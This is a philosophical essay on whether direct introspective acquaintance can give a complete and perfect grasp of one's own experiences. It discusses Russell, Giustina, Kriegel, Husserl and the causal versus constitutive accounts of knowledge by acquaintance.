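# Can Direct Awareness Give a Complete and Perfect Grasp of One's Own Experience?

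## What would it be to grasp an experience completely and perfectly?

The phenomenal character of an experience is what it is like for the person having it, such as how a stomach ache feels, how coffee tastes or how a red wall looks. Many philosophers think that people are aware of their own experiences directly, without inferring them from anything else, and call this direct awareness acquaintance. Bertrand Russell, who brought the term into wide philosophical use in the early twentieth century, held that someone acquainted with a colour knows that colour perfectly and completely. If he was right, and if the same is true of a person's own experiences, then a person's grasp of their own stomach ache could be as good as a grasp of anything can be. Philosophers disagree about whether it could, partly because "perfect" and "complete" can mean several things.

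A person can have an ache without examining it. Giustina, in *Introspective Acquaintance*, describes someone who keeps working through a fairly intense stomach ache, with most of their attention on the work. When a doctor later asks what the ache feels like, the patient cannot answer without attending to it. Attending to one's own current experience is introspection, and introspective acquaintance is the direct awareness of the experience that comes with it. This awareness is direct in that it does not depend on a judgement or on awareness of something else, and no further state or process stands between the patient and the ache. The doctor is in a worse position, and has to go by what the patient says and does.

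### Russell on knowing a colour

Russell set out the idea in *Knowledge by Acquaintance and Knowledge by Description*, the fifth chapter of *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912). He divided knowledge into knowledge of truths, or knowing that something is so, and knowledge of things, or knowing an item itself. English uses "know" for both. In the previous chapter, Russell compared the distinction to that between *savoir* and *connaître* in French, or *wissen* and *kennen* in German.

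Russell distinguished two kinds of knowledge of things. People have acquaintance with whatever they are directly aware of, "without the intermediary of any process of inference or any knowledge of truths". They have knowledge by description when they know that exactly one thing fits some description. For example, people now know the man in the iron mask only by description, because they know that he existed and various facts about him, but not who he was. Russell thought he knew even his own table only by description. He believed he was directly aware only of the colour, shape, hardness and smoothness that made up the table's appearance, which he called sense-data, and that he knew the table as the physical object that caused them.

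Knowledge by description always rests on some knowledge of truths, but acquaintance does not have to. Russell still thought it would be rash to assume that people are ever acquainted with a thing while knowing no truth about it. Kriegel, in *What Is Knowledge by Acquaintance?*, stresses that the independence is logical. Perhaps nobody ever hears a hum without also knowing that it is a sound, but knowing the hum is still different from knowing that fact about it.

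Russell then considered the particular shade of his table. He could say that it was brown and rather dark. Such statements would add to the truths he knew about the colour, but they would not make him know the colour itself any better. He wrote, "I know the colour perfectly and completely when I see it", and he thought further knowledge of the colour itself was impossible even in theory. *Russellian Acquaintance Revisited* (Proops, 2014) quotes a later passage from the same book, in which Russell made a similar point about pain. Someone with a toothache may know nothing of the causes a dentist could explain and still have a knowledge of the toothache "as complete as knowledge by acquaintance ever can be".

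Proops traces the claim to Russell's quarrel with the monistic idealists, philosophers such as Harold Joachim who thought that nobody could fully know a part of the world without knowing the whole. As Proops reconstructs their argument, knowing a thing thoroughly requires knowing its nature, which is everything true of it. Since everything is related to everything else, thorough knowledge of one toothache would require knowledge of the entire universe. Russell rejected the first premise. He held that a person can know a thing thoroughly by being acquainted with it, no matter which truths about it they don't know. The word "itself" in the colour passage marks this contrast. Russell was not claiming to know every truth about the colour, or even every truth about its intrinsic features.

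This makes it clearer what Russell was denying than what he was asserting. Michael Tye, a philosopher of mind, takes "perfect" to mean that learning truths about the colour cannot improve one's acquaintance with it. Proops replies that forgetting truths cannot make it worse either, so one could equally call acquaintance the most imperfect knowledge there is. This is a good reply, and behind it is a simpler worry that even if truths add nothing to acquaintance, it does not follow that acquaintance already takes in everything. A blurred glimpse of a face, for example, stays blurred however fully the face is described.

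Proops considers demanding readings, on which Russell meant acquaintance with every part of the sense-datum, or with every intrinsic fact about it. For Russell's later writings, he prefers a less demanding one. By 1914 Russell held that acquaintance has no degrees, and Proops suggests that Russell was borrowing the language of F. H. Bradley, an idealist who held that perfection has no degrees either. If so, knowing a colour perfectly is little more than being acquainted with it, however much of the colour the person takes in. Anyone who wants to make an interesting claim about aches needs a more demanding reading, on which the claim could turn out to be false.

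### From colours to experiences

Russell's example was a colour, which he did not consider an experience. According to *Experience* (2022), he held that the redness someone sees could go on existing with nobody acquainted with it, and that the experience of red consists in the person's acquaintance with it. Someone who sees red therefore knows the red by acquaintance, but knowing the *seeing* takes a further act. Russell allowed for this further act, remarking that when he saw the sun he was often aware of seeing it. He also counted desires, pleasures and pains among the things people know by introspection.

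When the claim is applied to experiences, it no longer requires some of Russell's other views. One can think that people are acquainted with their aches without believing in sense-data, and Giustina, in *Introspective Knowledge by Acquaintance* (2022), separates Russell's core idea from his views about which objects it covers. The claim also becomes more tempting in one respect, because a wall can be a different colour from how it looks, but it is hard to see how an ache could feel different from the way it feels.

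In other respects the claim is harder to defend. Russell thought that seeing a colour was enough for knowing it. But the person absorbed in work has an ache without attending to it, so grasping an experience seems to require attending to it as well as having it. And attention may change the ache. The nineteenth-century philosopher Franz Brentano argued that anger has already weakened somewhat by the time an angry person observes it, and Giustina thinks recent acquaintance theorists have neglected this problem. If Brentano was right, someone could have an excellent grasp of an ache while attending to it and a poorer grasp of how it felt a moment earlier.

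### Leaving nothing out and getting nothing wrong

A grasp of an experience is complete if it leaves out nothing of the experience's phenomenal character, and perfect if it presents the experience exactly as it is. Suppose the patient's ache is dull, low down and slowly pulsing, but the patient attends to it for a second and notices only that it is dull and low down. This grasp is accurate as far as it goes, but it is incomplete because it misses the pulsing.

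It is harder to construct a case where a grasp is complete but not perfect. Suppose the patient takes in every aspect of the ache, but the pulsing seems stronger than it is. One could say that the grasp is complete but wrong about one thing. One could also say that it is incomplete because it misses the true strength of the pulsing. On this stricter view, a complete grasp must also be perfect, though a perfect grasp can be incomplete on either view.

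Russell described something like perfection when he wrote that sense-data are "immediately known to me just as they are". Kriegel takes this to mean that there is nothing more to objects of acquaintance than the way they appear. Proops thinks that Russell was again answering the idealists, who held that knowing an object modifies it. An ache shows how these readings differ. Attention might leave the ache unchanged but present it wrongly, or it might dull the ache but present the duller ache faithfully. Perfection in the sense defined above rules out wrong presentation but allows the ache to change, so long as the grasp fits the ache that the person now has.

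Acquaintance needs an object, but that alone does not make it perfect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge by Acquaintance vs. Description* compares acquaintance to kicking, since nobody can kick a ball or be acquainted with a pain that does not exist. Giustina concludes that people cannot hallucinate in introspection, in the sense of seeming to have an experience when they have none. She adds that this leaves room for introspective illusion, in which someone has an experience but introspection attributes the wrong properties to it. A perfect grasp would have to exclude illusion as well. Perfection also differs from infallibility, which in its usual sense belongs to beliefs that cannot be false.

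### What "complete" could cover

Completeness needs more sorting, because "leaves nothing out" is an empty phrase until one says what there was to include.

A complete grasp could mean grasping the whole determinate character of this particular experience, down to its most specific properties. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge by Acquaintance and Knowledge by Description* gives the example of a ripe tomato, whose surface is coloured, more specifically red, and more specifically still vermilion. An ache likewise has some exact intensity, spread and rhythm, and a grasp that is complete in detail takes in all of it.

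Grasping an experience completely and perfectly could mean having all the information about its phenomenology that a person can acquire by introspecting. This is how Giustina defines a full grasp of an experience's phenomenology.

Or it could mean the essence of the quality, that is, what makes painfulness the quality it is. The fifth of Oxford's 2007 John Locke Lectures noted that some explanations of acquaintance imply knowledge of a thing's essential nature. Revelation is the thesis that having an experience puts a person in a position to know the essence of its phenomenal character.

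The patient in the doctor's surgery can meet the introspective standard and fail the other two. Suppose the patient attends to the ache as carefully as possible and notices everything that can be noticed by introspection. Suppose also that the ache's intensity flickers in steps too small to notice, and that the flicker is part of how the ache feels. The patient then misses some of the ache's determinate character. Some philosophers will reject the second supposition because they think a difference nobody could notice from the inside makes no difference to what an experience is like. For them, completeness in detail and completeness by the introspective standard are the same. But they need an argument for this, since the definition of phenomenal character does not settle it.

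The patient may know just as little about the essence of the pain. They may be unable to tell whether its painfulness is fundamentally an activity of the nervous system, or whether its badness lies in the feeling or in the wish for it to stop. A defender of revelation can reply that people may grasp an essence without being able to put it into words. Perhaps so, but careful attention alone does not guarantee such a grasp. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, acquaintance theorists themselves accept that something can be given to a person without its whole nature being given. Noticing every flicker in an ache would not obviously reveal what painfulness essentially is, and someone who already knew that could still miss the flicker in this particular ache.

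The introspective standard is the easiest of these to meet, but it measures the grasp against the capacity that produces it, so a creature with very crude introspection could pass with a very crude grasp. Russell's remark about the toothache has the same limitation, because knowledge can be as complete as acquaintance allows without being very complete. His remark about the colour was bolder, because he ruled out any further knowledge of the colour itself.

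### Who holds such a view now

Few philosophers today go as far as Russell did about colour. Those who come closest follow him in treating acquaintance as a kind of knowledge. Pallagrosi and Cortesi (2023), in *The Stalemate Between Causal and Constitutive Accounts of Introspective Knowledge by Acquaintance*, count Matt Duncan, David Pitt, Sam Coleman and Giustina among them. Treating acquaintance as knowledge does not by itself make that knowledge complete, but Giustina adds that only someone who has felt pain can fully grasp what it feels like, and that acquaintance makes maximally determinate information about an experience available. Philip Goff, Kelly Trogdon and Michelle Liu hold that experiences reveal their essential nature.

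Most acquaintance theorists value acquaintance because it produces or justifies true beliefs about experience, and Pallagrosi and Cortesi observe that they usually don't rely on Russell's idea of a "perfect and complete" grasp. Gertler, in *Renewed Acquaintance* (2012), explicitly stays neutral on that idea. She defends the more modest thesis that some introspective judgements are directly tied to the experiences that make them true, have justification that depends only on the person's conscious states, and are more strongly justified than any empirical judgement that lacks these features. Her thesis would still hold even if some people never formed such a judgement. More generally, Bayne notes in *Introspective Insecurity* (2015) that even optimists about introspection rarely claim exhaustive and infallible access to consciousness.

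Kriegel wants to keep knowledge by acquaintance but give up the guarantees Russell attached to it. He does not believe that human psychology includes an infallible relation of the kind Russell described, except possibly in a narrow range of introspective cases.

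## How does a perfect grasp differ from an infallible belief?

The guarantees that Kriegel wants to give up are easy to confuse. Suppose the patient attends to the stomach ache and tells the doctor that it is dull. The patient has both an awareness of the ache and a belief about it. Philosophers who say that people cannot be wrong about their own experiences have usually meant such beliefs, whereas Russell's claim about the colour concerned awareness.

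### Guarantees for beliefs

Phenomenal beliefs are beliefs about the phenomenal character of one's own current experience, and they are infallible if they cannot be false. If so, anyone who believes their ache is dull must be right. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* limits the claim of infallibility to beliefs that people form by introspecting. A person may wrongly believe they are angry because a usually reliable friend insists that they are, but they did not form that belief by introspecting.

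Alston (1971), in *Varieties of Privileged Access*, distinguished infallibility from several guarantees that philosophers often confuse with it. A belief is incorrigible if nobody else could show it to be mistaken. A patient might misjudge an ache in a way that no scan or question could reveal, and the belief would then be incorrigible but false. Alston quotes the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who thought that someone speaking about their own thoughts and feelings "may not be infallible, but still his word is sovereign".

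Certainty can mean a feeling of complete confidence or a right to feel it. The feeling alone has little value. Small children often cannot imagine that their parents are mistaken, but Alston points out that this does not put them in a better position to know things. The right to feel certain comes in degrees. The highest degree amounts to infallibility, since the strongest possible warrant for a belief is that it cannot be false. Alston calls a slightly weaker kind indubitability, which requires only that nobody could have grounds for doubting the belief.

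Self-intimation is the converse of infallibility. An experience is self-intimating if nobody could have it without knowing that they had it. Alston compares the two using the traditional analysis of knowledge, on which a person knows something if they believe it, are justified in believing it, and it is true. Infallibility means that having the belief guarantees that it is true and justified, while self-intimation means that the truth guarantees that the person has the belief and is justified in it. Neither implies the other. An infallible person might have aches they held no beliefs about, and a person whose aches were all self-intimating might still sometimes believe they had an ache when they did not.

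In these senses, only beliefs and the claims that express them can be infallible, incorrigible or certain. The patient's awareness of the ache is neither true nor false, so the doctor cannot correct it. But one can restate self-intimation without mentioning belief, as the claim that nobody could have the experience without being *aware* of it.

Completeness and perfection seem to be for awareness what self-intimation and infallibility are for belief. In a passage Alston quotes, David Hume wrote that sensations must "appear in every particular what they are, and be what they appear". The first half means that nothing in a sensation is missing from its appearance, and the second half means that the appearance is not false. Alston reads both halves as claims about beliefs, but Hume was writing about how sensations appear, and it takes a further argument to show what a person believes about them.

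### Attending to an ache and judging what it is

The further argument has to get from awareness of a thing to awareness of a fact about it. Giustina and Kriegel (2017) discuss this gap in *Fact-Introspection, Thing-Introspection, and Inner Awareness*, starting from the philosopher Fred Dretske's distinction between seeing a green tree and seeing *that* the tree is green. A cat can smell burning toast without having any idea of what toast is, so it is aware of the toast without being aware that toast is burning.

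Giustina and Kriegel think the same is true of introspection. In thing-introspection, a hungry person attends to their hunger without classifying it, while in fact-introspection they introspect that they are hungry. The two differ in three ways.

Thing-introspection has an object, such as one's hunger, while fact-introspection has a proposition, such as that one is hungry. Giustina and Kriegel support this distinction with a test from logic. If someone introspects their hunger, and the hunger is mild, then they introspect a mild hunger. But someone who is mildly hungry can introspect *that* they are hungry without introspecting that they are mildly hungry, because they may have paid no attention to how strong the hunger was.

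The test also shows that a report of thing-introspection can be true even if the person has missed a feature of the experience. Someone who attends to their mild hunger counts as introspecting a mild hunger whether or not they notice that it is mild, just as someone can see the tallest tree in a garden without knowing its height. A complete grasp requires the person to take in every feature of the experience's phenomenal character, not just to be aware of an experience that has those features.

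Fact-introspection also requires concepts, while thing-introspection does not. People cannot introspect that they are hungry without a concept of hunger, but they can attend to the taste of their first oyster before they have any concept for it. One might object that they must at least think of it as "this feeling". Giustina and Kriegel doubt that people always do, but if the objection is right, the definition can be loosened to allow a concept as general as "feeling" or "experience" and nothing more specific. This seems a reasonable concession, since classifying the taste among other tastes would still be a further step.

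Finally, people can put fact-introspection directly into words. Someone who notices a faint, unfamiliar scent can attend to it and even give it a private name, but they cannot describe it to anyone without classifying it. When the patient tells the doctor that the ache is dull, they have already gone beyond attending to it and classified it as dull.

Giustina and Kriegel allow that the two kinds of introspection may always occur together. Perhaps adults label an ache the moment they attend to it. But they hold, as Russell did about acquaintance and knowledge of truths, that attending to the ache and labelling it are still different, so one can go well while the other goes badly.

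### When the label is wrong

A person who sips from a can of Orangina, an orange drink, without knowing that someone has filled it with chocolate milk may be too surprised at first to say, even to themselves, what it tastes like. Giustina and Kriegel hold that the drinker is nonetheless aware of what the experience is like. For a moment, the drinker is aware of the taste but has no belief about what kind of taste it is, so there is not yet a belief that could be true or false.

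A second case, from the philosopher David Rosenthal, involves an actual mistake. A dentist drills into an anaesthetised tooth, and the patient takes the sensation for a dull pain but later realises that it is only pressure. Giustina and Kriegel say that the feeling need not change when the patient reclassifies it. If it does not, the patient was aware of the pressure all along and had misclassified it.

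In the dental case, the patient's awareness could be complete and perfect even though the belief "I am in pain" is false. The case doesn't show that the awareness was complete and perfect, since a frightened patient might have missed much of what the pressure felt like. But it does show that a false belief is compatible with an excellent grasp, which is enough to distinguish a perfect grasp from an infallible belief.

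Giustina and Kriegel argue for a stronger claim, that mistakes in introspection generally come from labelling the experience. To call an experience hunger is to group it with other experiences, most of which the person is not attending to at the time, and the grouping can go wrong even if the awareness does not. They compare this to a person with excellent eyesight who takes an octagonal stop sign to be round because a brain lesion makes them keep applying the wrong shape concepts. They use the point against sceptics about introspection such as Eric Schwitzgebel, and they challenge critics to produce a mistaken judgement that is more plausibly due to the awareness than to the concept.

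This challenge is harder to meet than it may seem, partly because other people can learn about thing-introspection only through the judgements it leads to. In an example reported by the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Paul Churchland imagined a captured spy whose interrogators press a hot iron briefly against his back nineteen times and then secretly use an ice cube. Churchland thought the spy would at first believe that he was in pain. The spy might feel cold and mislabel it, his fear might produce a real flash of pain, in which case he is right, or he might feel cold while his awareness presents it as burning. In all three cases he would cry out and say much the same thing afterwards. Critics and defenders can therefore almost never show whether the awareness was at fault, so the fact that nobody has met the challenge is only weak evidence that awareness is accurate.

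### A belief that cannot be false

Conversely, some beliefs about an experience may be immune to error however poor the person's grasp of it. Suppose the patient attends to the ache and thinks only "I feel like this", where "this" refers to whatever quality the patient is attending to. Giustina and Kriegel discuss a judgement of nearly the same form, "this is like that". A person who makes it does not compare the experience with past ones, and so avoids the usual source of mistakes. Giustina and Kriegel leave open whether such a judgement can be false but see good reasons to think it can't. Several theories of infallible belief depend on concepts that work in a similar way.

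On Giustina and Kriegel's account, a person first introspects that something is so and then accepts it, and an error could also arise at this second step. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal, and someone who accepts the appearance forms a false belief. Giustina and Kriegel do not settle whether accepting "this is like that" carries any risk. It is hard to see what the risk would be, since there seems to be nothing to accept beyond what the person is pointing at.

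Even if "I feel like this" cannot be false, that has little to do with how well the patient grasps the ache. A lost hiker can truly think "I am here" without knowing anything about where that is. Similarly, a patient who attends to the ache for a second and misses its pulsing can think "I feel like this" with no more risk of error than a patient who has studied every pulse. If "this" covers only what the hurried patient noticed, the belief is true of the dullness and the location. If it covers the whole ache, the belief is also true of the pulsing the patient missed, but in neither case would it help the doctor.

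A person can therefore have either a perfect grasp of an experience or an infallible belief about it without having the other. The examples below assume that a complete and perfect grasp is possible and that the belief "I feel like this" cannot be false.

| | The belief cannot be false | The belief can be false |
|---|---|---|
| Complete and perfect grasp | A patient takes in everything about how an ache feels and thinks "I feel like this". | A dental patient takes in everything about how the pressure feels and thinks "this is pain". |
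| Incomplete or distorted grasp | A patient misses the pulsing of an ache and thinks "I feel like this". | A patient misses the pulsing of an ache and thinks "this ache is steady". |

The drinker with the chocolate milk has no place in the table until they form a belief.

### Can awareness be infallible if it makes no claim?

Russell thought that knowledge of truths has an opposite, error, but that knowledge by acquaintance has none, because a person either has it or does not. People may draw wrong conclusions from what they are acquainted with, but, as he wrote in *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912), "the acquaintance itself cannot be deceptive".

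The American philosopher C. I. Lewis agreed that direct apprehension of experience could not be mistaken, and for that reason he declined to call it knowledge. In a passage that Alston quotes, he wrote that such apprehensions are not judgements. David Armstrong later pressed a similar worry against infallible introspective beliefs, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives as a slogan: "If you can't be wrong, then you can't be right either." Whether or not this objection succeeds against beliefs, it is a serious one for awareness. If awareness of an ache avoids error only because it makes no claim, its freedom from error is no more an achievement than a stone's.

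Kriegel accepts that a state with no claim in it is neither true nor false, but he thinks it can still succeed or fail. The belief that a certain dog is brown can fail because the dog does not exist or because it is not brown. An awareness of the dog attributes nothing to it, so it can fail only if the dog does not exist.

Kriegel then adapts an account of infallible knowledge from David Lewis, who held that a person knows something only if their evidence rules out every possibility in which it is false. In Kriegel's version, awareness of a thing is infallible if the thing exists in every possible situation in which the person's perceptual experiences, recollections and introspective impressions are exactly as they actually are. Seeing a tomato fails this test if a perfect hallucination of a tomato is possible, because everything would then seem the same to the person with no tomato there.

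Whether awareness of an ache counts as infallible depends largely on what the situations being compared must share. If the shared experiences include the ache itself, then it exists in every situation, and even the haziest awareness of it passes the test. If the situations must share only the person's introspective impression of an ache, it is an open question whether someone could have that impression without the ache. In both versions, passing the test guarantees only that the ache exists.

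That guarantee doesn't make the patient's grasp complete, because the patient can be aware of an ache that certainly exists and still miss its pulsing. It also doesn't obviously rule out distortion, since the ache also exists in the introspective illusions that Giustina allows for.

Kriegel has a possible reply about distortion, since he holds that awareness without predication can fail only in a way comparable to hallucination, not illusion. If a person's awareness does not present the ache as being any particular way, it cannot present the ache wrongly, but it cannot present it correctly either, so there is no sense in which the awareness fits the ache exactly. A defender of perfect grasp needs awareness in which the ache's pulsing seems to have some particular strength, even if the person has no concept for that strength. Such awareness can be inaccurate, and the ache's existence does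 not make it accurate.

Giustina and Kriegel describe a stronger guarantee that would also exclude inaccuracy. They call a kind of representation *de facto* infallible if it is necessarily accurate about independent facts, and *de jure* infallible if the way it represents the facts determines what they are. An umpire with flawless eyesight would be infallible in the first way. If the rules made a ball out whenever the umpire called it out, the umpire would be infallible in the second way, even with poor eyesight.

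Giustina and Kriegel argue that thing-introspection is *de jure* infallible if a certain theory of consciousness is correct. According to this theory, an experience has a reddish character because it represents itself as having one, and introspecting it means paying more attention to this self-representation. Introspection could then not get the character wrong, though "no thanks to any special cognitive achievement". Giustina and Kriegel assume the theory without arguing for it, so they present their conclusion as conditional. They also allow that the extra attention may change what the experience is like, in which case the guarantee covers only the experience as it is while being examined.

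### Husserl on certain but incomplete evidence

Edmund Husserl, the founder of the philosophical movement phenomenology, at first linked certainty and completeness but later separated them. According to Bitbol and Petitmengin (2013), in *On the possibility and reality of introspection*, he held in 1913 that people see a physical object from only one side at a time, so they can always be wrong about what it is, whereas a current experience appears just as it is. He therefore considered perception of one's own experience both certain and complete.

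Husserl used "evidence" to mean having a thing itself present to the mind, as opposed to merely thinking about it. Evidence is adequate when nothing about the thing is merely expected or assumed, and apodictic when the person cannot conceive of the thing's not existing. According to *Husserl's Two Truths, Adequate and apodictic evidence*, Husserl originally thought that certainty was added to evidence that was already adequate, but he separated the two in the first of his *Cartesian Meditations*, which appeared in French in 1931. He wrote that evidence could be apodictic without being adequate.

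Husserl's example was a person's experience of themselves. A person cannot conceive of not existing while thinking about the matter, but very little of them is fully present at that moment. Husserl thought that only the "living present" was strictly adequate. The rest includes the person's past, most of it obscure, and abilities and habits that they assume they have but are not currently experiencing. He compared this to seeing a physical thing, which is also directly present even though most of it is out of view.

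Husserl's example supports the distinction better than it supports any conclusion about aches. The things missing in it are mostly the person's past and abilities, which are not part of how an ache feels now. Husserl also regarded one's own existence as beyond doubt, but he was not yet willing to say the same of each particular experience.

His reason for changing his mind does apply to aches, however. *From adequacy to apodicticity* (Cai, 2013) argues that he changed it because he recognized that reflection on experience takes place in time, so it too involves more than is strictly present. A pulsing ache has a rhythm that takes time to unfold. If the patient is fully aware of only the present instant, they are never fully aware of the whole rhythm, however certain they are that something hurts. To grasp it completely, they would need an awareness that spans at least a beat or two and retains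 the earlier beat as it actually felt.

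## Is being aware of an experience already a way of knowing it?

Someone who attends to an ache without forming any belief about it is aware of the ache, but philosophers disagree about whether that awareness is knowledge. Russell thought it was. C. I. Lewis agreed that such awareness cannot be mistaken but would not call it knowledge. If Lewis was right, Russell was wrong to say that he *knew* a colour completely just by seeing it. He might still have grasped the colour completely, but it would be unclear what value that grasp had if it gave him no knowledge.

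Giustina traces part of the disagreement to different readings of "by" in "knowledge by acquaintance". On the causal view, acquaintance produces or justifies knowledge, and that knowledge consists of beliefs, such as a patient's belief that an ache is dull. On the constitutive view, acquaintance is itself knowledge, so the patient knows the ache simply by attending to it. Some defenders of the causal view suspect that Russell confused acquaintance with the knowledge it leads to.

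Causal theorists have to explain how acquaintance supports a belief. The philosopher Richard Fumerton says the patient must be acquainted with the fact that the ache is dull, the thought that it is dull, and the correspondence between the two. Pallagrosi and Cortesi object that people who know how they feel do not seem to notice any such correspondence. Many causal theorists have dropped this requirement. They say that attending to the ache gives the patient a special concept of it, which ties the belief directly to the ache.

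The constitutive view has its own requirement, attention. Giustina holds that people know an experience by acquaintance if and only if they are directly and attentively aware of it. She compares this requirement to the one that a true belief must be justified to count as knowledge. She admits that the comparison is sketchy, and Pallagrosi and Cortesi point out that nobody has said how much attention is enough.

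### What someone who has never felt pain is missing

People with congenital analgesia, a rare condition, never feel physical pain. Suppose the patient's doctor has this condition and asks what pain is like. The patient can say that it is unpleasant and makes people want to cry out, and the doctor can learn these facts. But the doctor cannot fully understand what "unpleasant" means here, and Giustina thinks no informative description would give the doctor what feeling a single pain would.

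She builds her argument for the constitutive view on this case. Her first premise is that, for every kind of experience, there is some knowledge that people can get only by being acquainted with the experience, not from testimony. She adds that only the causal and constitutive views could explain this, and that the constitutive view explains it better. She concludes that there is good reason to accept the constitutive view, though other considerations could outweigh that reason.

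One objection to the premise about testimony is named after David Hume's missing shade of blue. Hume thought that someone who had seen every shade of blue but one could form an idea of the missing shade unaided. Similarly, the listener might come to know a sensation they have never had if the patient describes it with enough comparisons. The patient might say that it is unpleasant but not painful, that it resembles an itch without the urge to scratch, and that it is a little like being tickled.

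Giustina replies that the comparisons might help in two ways. They might let the listener imagine the sensation, but then the listener becomes acquainted with what they imagine. Or they might only teach the listener how the sensation resembles and differs from others, which is useful but leaves out how it feels. Similarly, she says that if an evil demon gave a pain-free person a false memory of pain, the memory could teach them what pain is like only by reproducing how pain feels.

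This is a reasonable defence of the premise, but it makes the argument less useful for showing that acquaintance is complete. Imagined itches and remembered toothaches are usually fainter and vaguer than real ones. If acquaintance with a faint copy is enough to learn what a sensation is like, people can learn what it is like while missing much of its character.

Another objection is that the missing knowledge consists of ordinary truths that nobody has found the words for. Giustina answers that even if the patient could state these truths perfectly, the doctor could not think them. The doctor can have a concept of pain as the state that bodily damage usually causes and that makes people scream, but not a concept of pain as a feeling, because forming that concept requires having felt pain.

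### How much does acquaintance add?

Giustina describes what the doctor lacks as information. She takes her account of information from Fred Dretske, who followed the mathematician Claude Shannon in treating it as the exclusion of possibilities. Suppose someone draws a ball from a box of eight balls numbered 1 to 8. Learning that it was number 3 excludes seven possibilities, while learning that it was odd excludes only four.

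If all eight balls are equally likely, we can measure the information in bits as the base-2 logarithm of the number of possibilities before divided by the number left afterwards. Learning the number leaves one possibility out of eight, which gives log₂(8/1) = 3 bits. Learning that the number is odd leaves four, which gives log₂(8/4) = 1 bit.

Dretske also distinguished between carrying information in digital and analog form. A text message saying that someone has smashed your kitchen window carries in digital form the information that the window is smashed, because it carries no more specific information about the window. A photograph carries the same information in analog form, because it also shows which part broke and how bad the damage is.

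The concept "dull" applies to many aches that feel slightly different, so believing that an ache is dull does not settle exactly how it feels. Giustina holds that acquaintance, or direct awareness of the ache, lets people acquire information about exactly how it feels because acquaintance uses no concepts.

Dretske's definition does not support a claim that strong. A signal only has to be more specific than a fact to carry it in analog form, and it can still leave out a great deal. For example, the statement "it was number 3" carries in analog form the information that the ball was odd-numbered, although it is made of concepts and omits the ball's colour and weight. Similarly, a photograph with limited resolution might show the hole in the window but miss the hairline cracks around it. The patient's awareness of the ache could likewise be much richer than the belief that it is dull and still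 miss the pulsing.

A full grasp in Giustina's sense can have such gaps too, because it requires only the maximal information that introspection can acquire. Suppose an ache's intensity could have any of sixty-four equally likely values, and even the most careful introspection can only sort them into eight bands of eight. A patient who identifies the right band excludes fifty-six values and gains 3 bits. They have a full grasp of the intensity by Giustina's definition, but identifying the exact value would take 6 bits. Introspection may be able to detect every difference in real aches, but the definition doesn't require this.

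Ordinary acquaintance need not amount to a full grasp of an experience. Giustina thinks that people who introspect more attentively have access to more determinate properties, and so gain more information. Someone who briefly notices an ache may therefore know it by acquaintance and still have more to learn by attending to it closely.

The case of the pain-free doctor shows that feeling pain is necessary for fully grasping what pain is like, but not that it is sufficient. Even a patient who had noticed very little about the ache would know something that the doctor does not.

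### Could a special concept explain the difference?

Causal theorists can agree that the doctor lacks something that only pain could provide, and say that this missing thing is a belief. The philosopher David Chalmers holds that people can form direct phenomenal concepts by attending to an experience, and that these concepts partly consist of the quality attended to. The patient can use such a concept to think "this is so-and-so", where "so-and-so" picks out the painful quality by how it feels. The doctor cannot form the concept and so cannot have the belief.

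Giustina replies that the important step is acquaintance, which comes before the concept and supplies the information that gives the concept its content. Once the doctor has felt a pain and can use this information in thinking and acting, the gap between doctor and patient has closed, whether or not the doctor then forms a belief.

To support this, Giustina imagines creatures that have experiences and can attend to them but cannot think in propositions. One has felt pain and another has not. The first seems to know something the second does not, namely what pain is like, and this knowledge cannot be a belief because neither creature has beliefs. To answer the objection that such creatures hardly know anything, Giustina compares them with philosophical zombies, which have no conscious experience. The creatures seem better off than zombies that also cannot think in propositions, because the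 creatures have conscious information about how things feel.

Pallagrosi and Cortesi restate the example with creatures that cannot form any concepts, and argue that the two sides then reach a stalemate because they disagree about what a concept is. Giustina thinks that a concept must enable people to distinguish an experience from others and to recognise it as one of a type. Having a direct phenomenal concept takes much less, because it does not have to enable anyone to classify an experience. A causal theorist can say that attending to a quality is already a way of pointing at it, and that the concept requires nothing more. Anyone who attends to a pain would then form the concept automatically, so creatures that attend to their pains but have no concepts would be impossible.

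The constitutive theorist can then imagine creatures that form these concepts but cannot combine them into beliefs. The causal theorist may find these creatures impossible as well. If a creature has both the concept "this" and the concept "so-and-so", it is hard to say what would stop it from thinking "this is so-and-so".

Pallagrosi and Cortesi find it implausible that attention also produces the belief automatically, because people would then form a new belief about every experience they attended to. More plausibly, attention puts people in a position to form the belief, whether or not they do. If someone attends to a pain without forming the belief, the constitutive theorist says that they already know the pain, while the causal theorist says that they do not yet know anything about it, each relying on their own definition of knowledge.

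Pallagrosi and Cortesi think the constitutive theorist has some possible responses. Few philosophers believe that attention alone can create a concept, and Chalmers told them in conversation that he is now inclined to think people can attend to a quality without forming a concept of it. If he is right, the creatures without concepts are possible after all, and causal theorists lose their best reply. Causal theorists could still ask what besides attention is needed to form a concept, which nobody has explained clearly.

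This dispute matters less to completeness than to the theory of knowledge, because both sides agree that people get their information about how pain feels from acquaintance. If the patient's attention missed the pulsing, forming a concept based on that attention or calling it knowledge would not add the pulsing.

### Can awareness without concepts give anyone a reason?

The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars raised a more general problem for the constitutive view in 1956. He wrote that to call a state knowledge is to place it in "the logical space of reasons", meaning that it must be able to help defend a person's claims. Kriegel, in *Knowledge-by-Acquaintance First*, reconstructs the argument with an example from speech. Someone who tells you that the table is brown may give you a reason to believe it, but if they blurt out "brown table" without meaning that there is one, they give you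 no reason to believe anything.

Awareness without concepts seems to be like the blurting. It does not represent the ache as dull or as anything else, so it is hard to see how it could give the patient a reason to believe that the ache is dull. If the awareness did represent the ache as dull, it would need support just as a belief does. Either way, awareness could not support beliefs without needing support itself.

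Kriegel also describes two critics who objected decades earlier to the idea that acquaintance is passive. In 1919, Beatrice Edgell called knowledge by acquaintance "a myth invented by epistemology", because merely receiving something did not seem to her to be knowing it. Dawes Hicks doubted that purely passive awareness occurs at all, and thought that even the crudest sensing involves discriminating and comparing. His doubt is the greater threat to a perfect grasp. Giustina and Kriegel blame introspective mistakes on how people label their experiences, but if people cannot be aware of an experience without comparing it with others, some of those mistakes could affect the awareness too.

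Kriegel answers Sellars by arguing that acquaintance, though it is not itself a claim, can justify a belief by showing a person what makes the belief true. If the patient believes that the ache is dull and is acquainted with what makes this belief true, the belief is not arbitrary.

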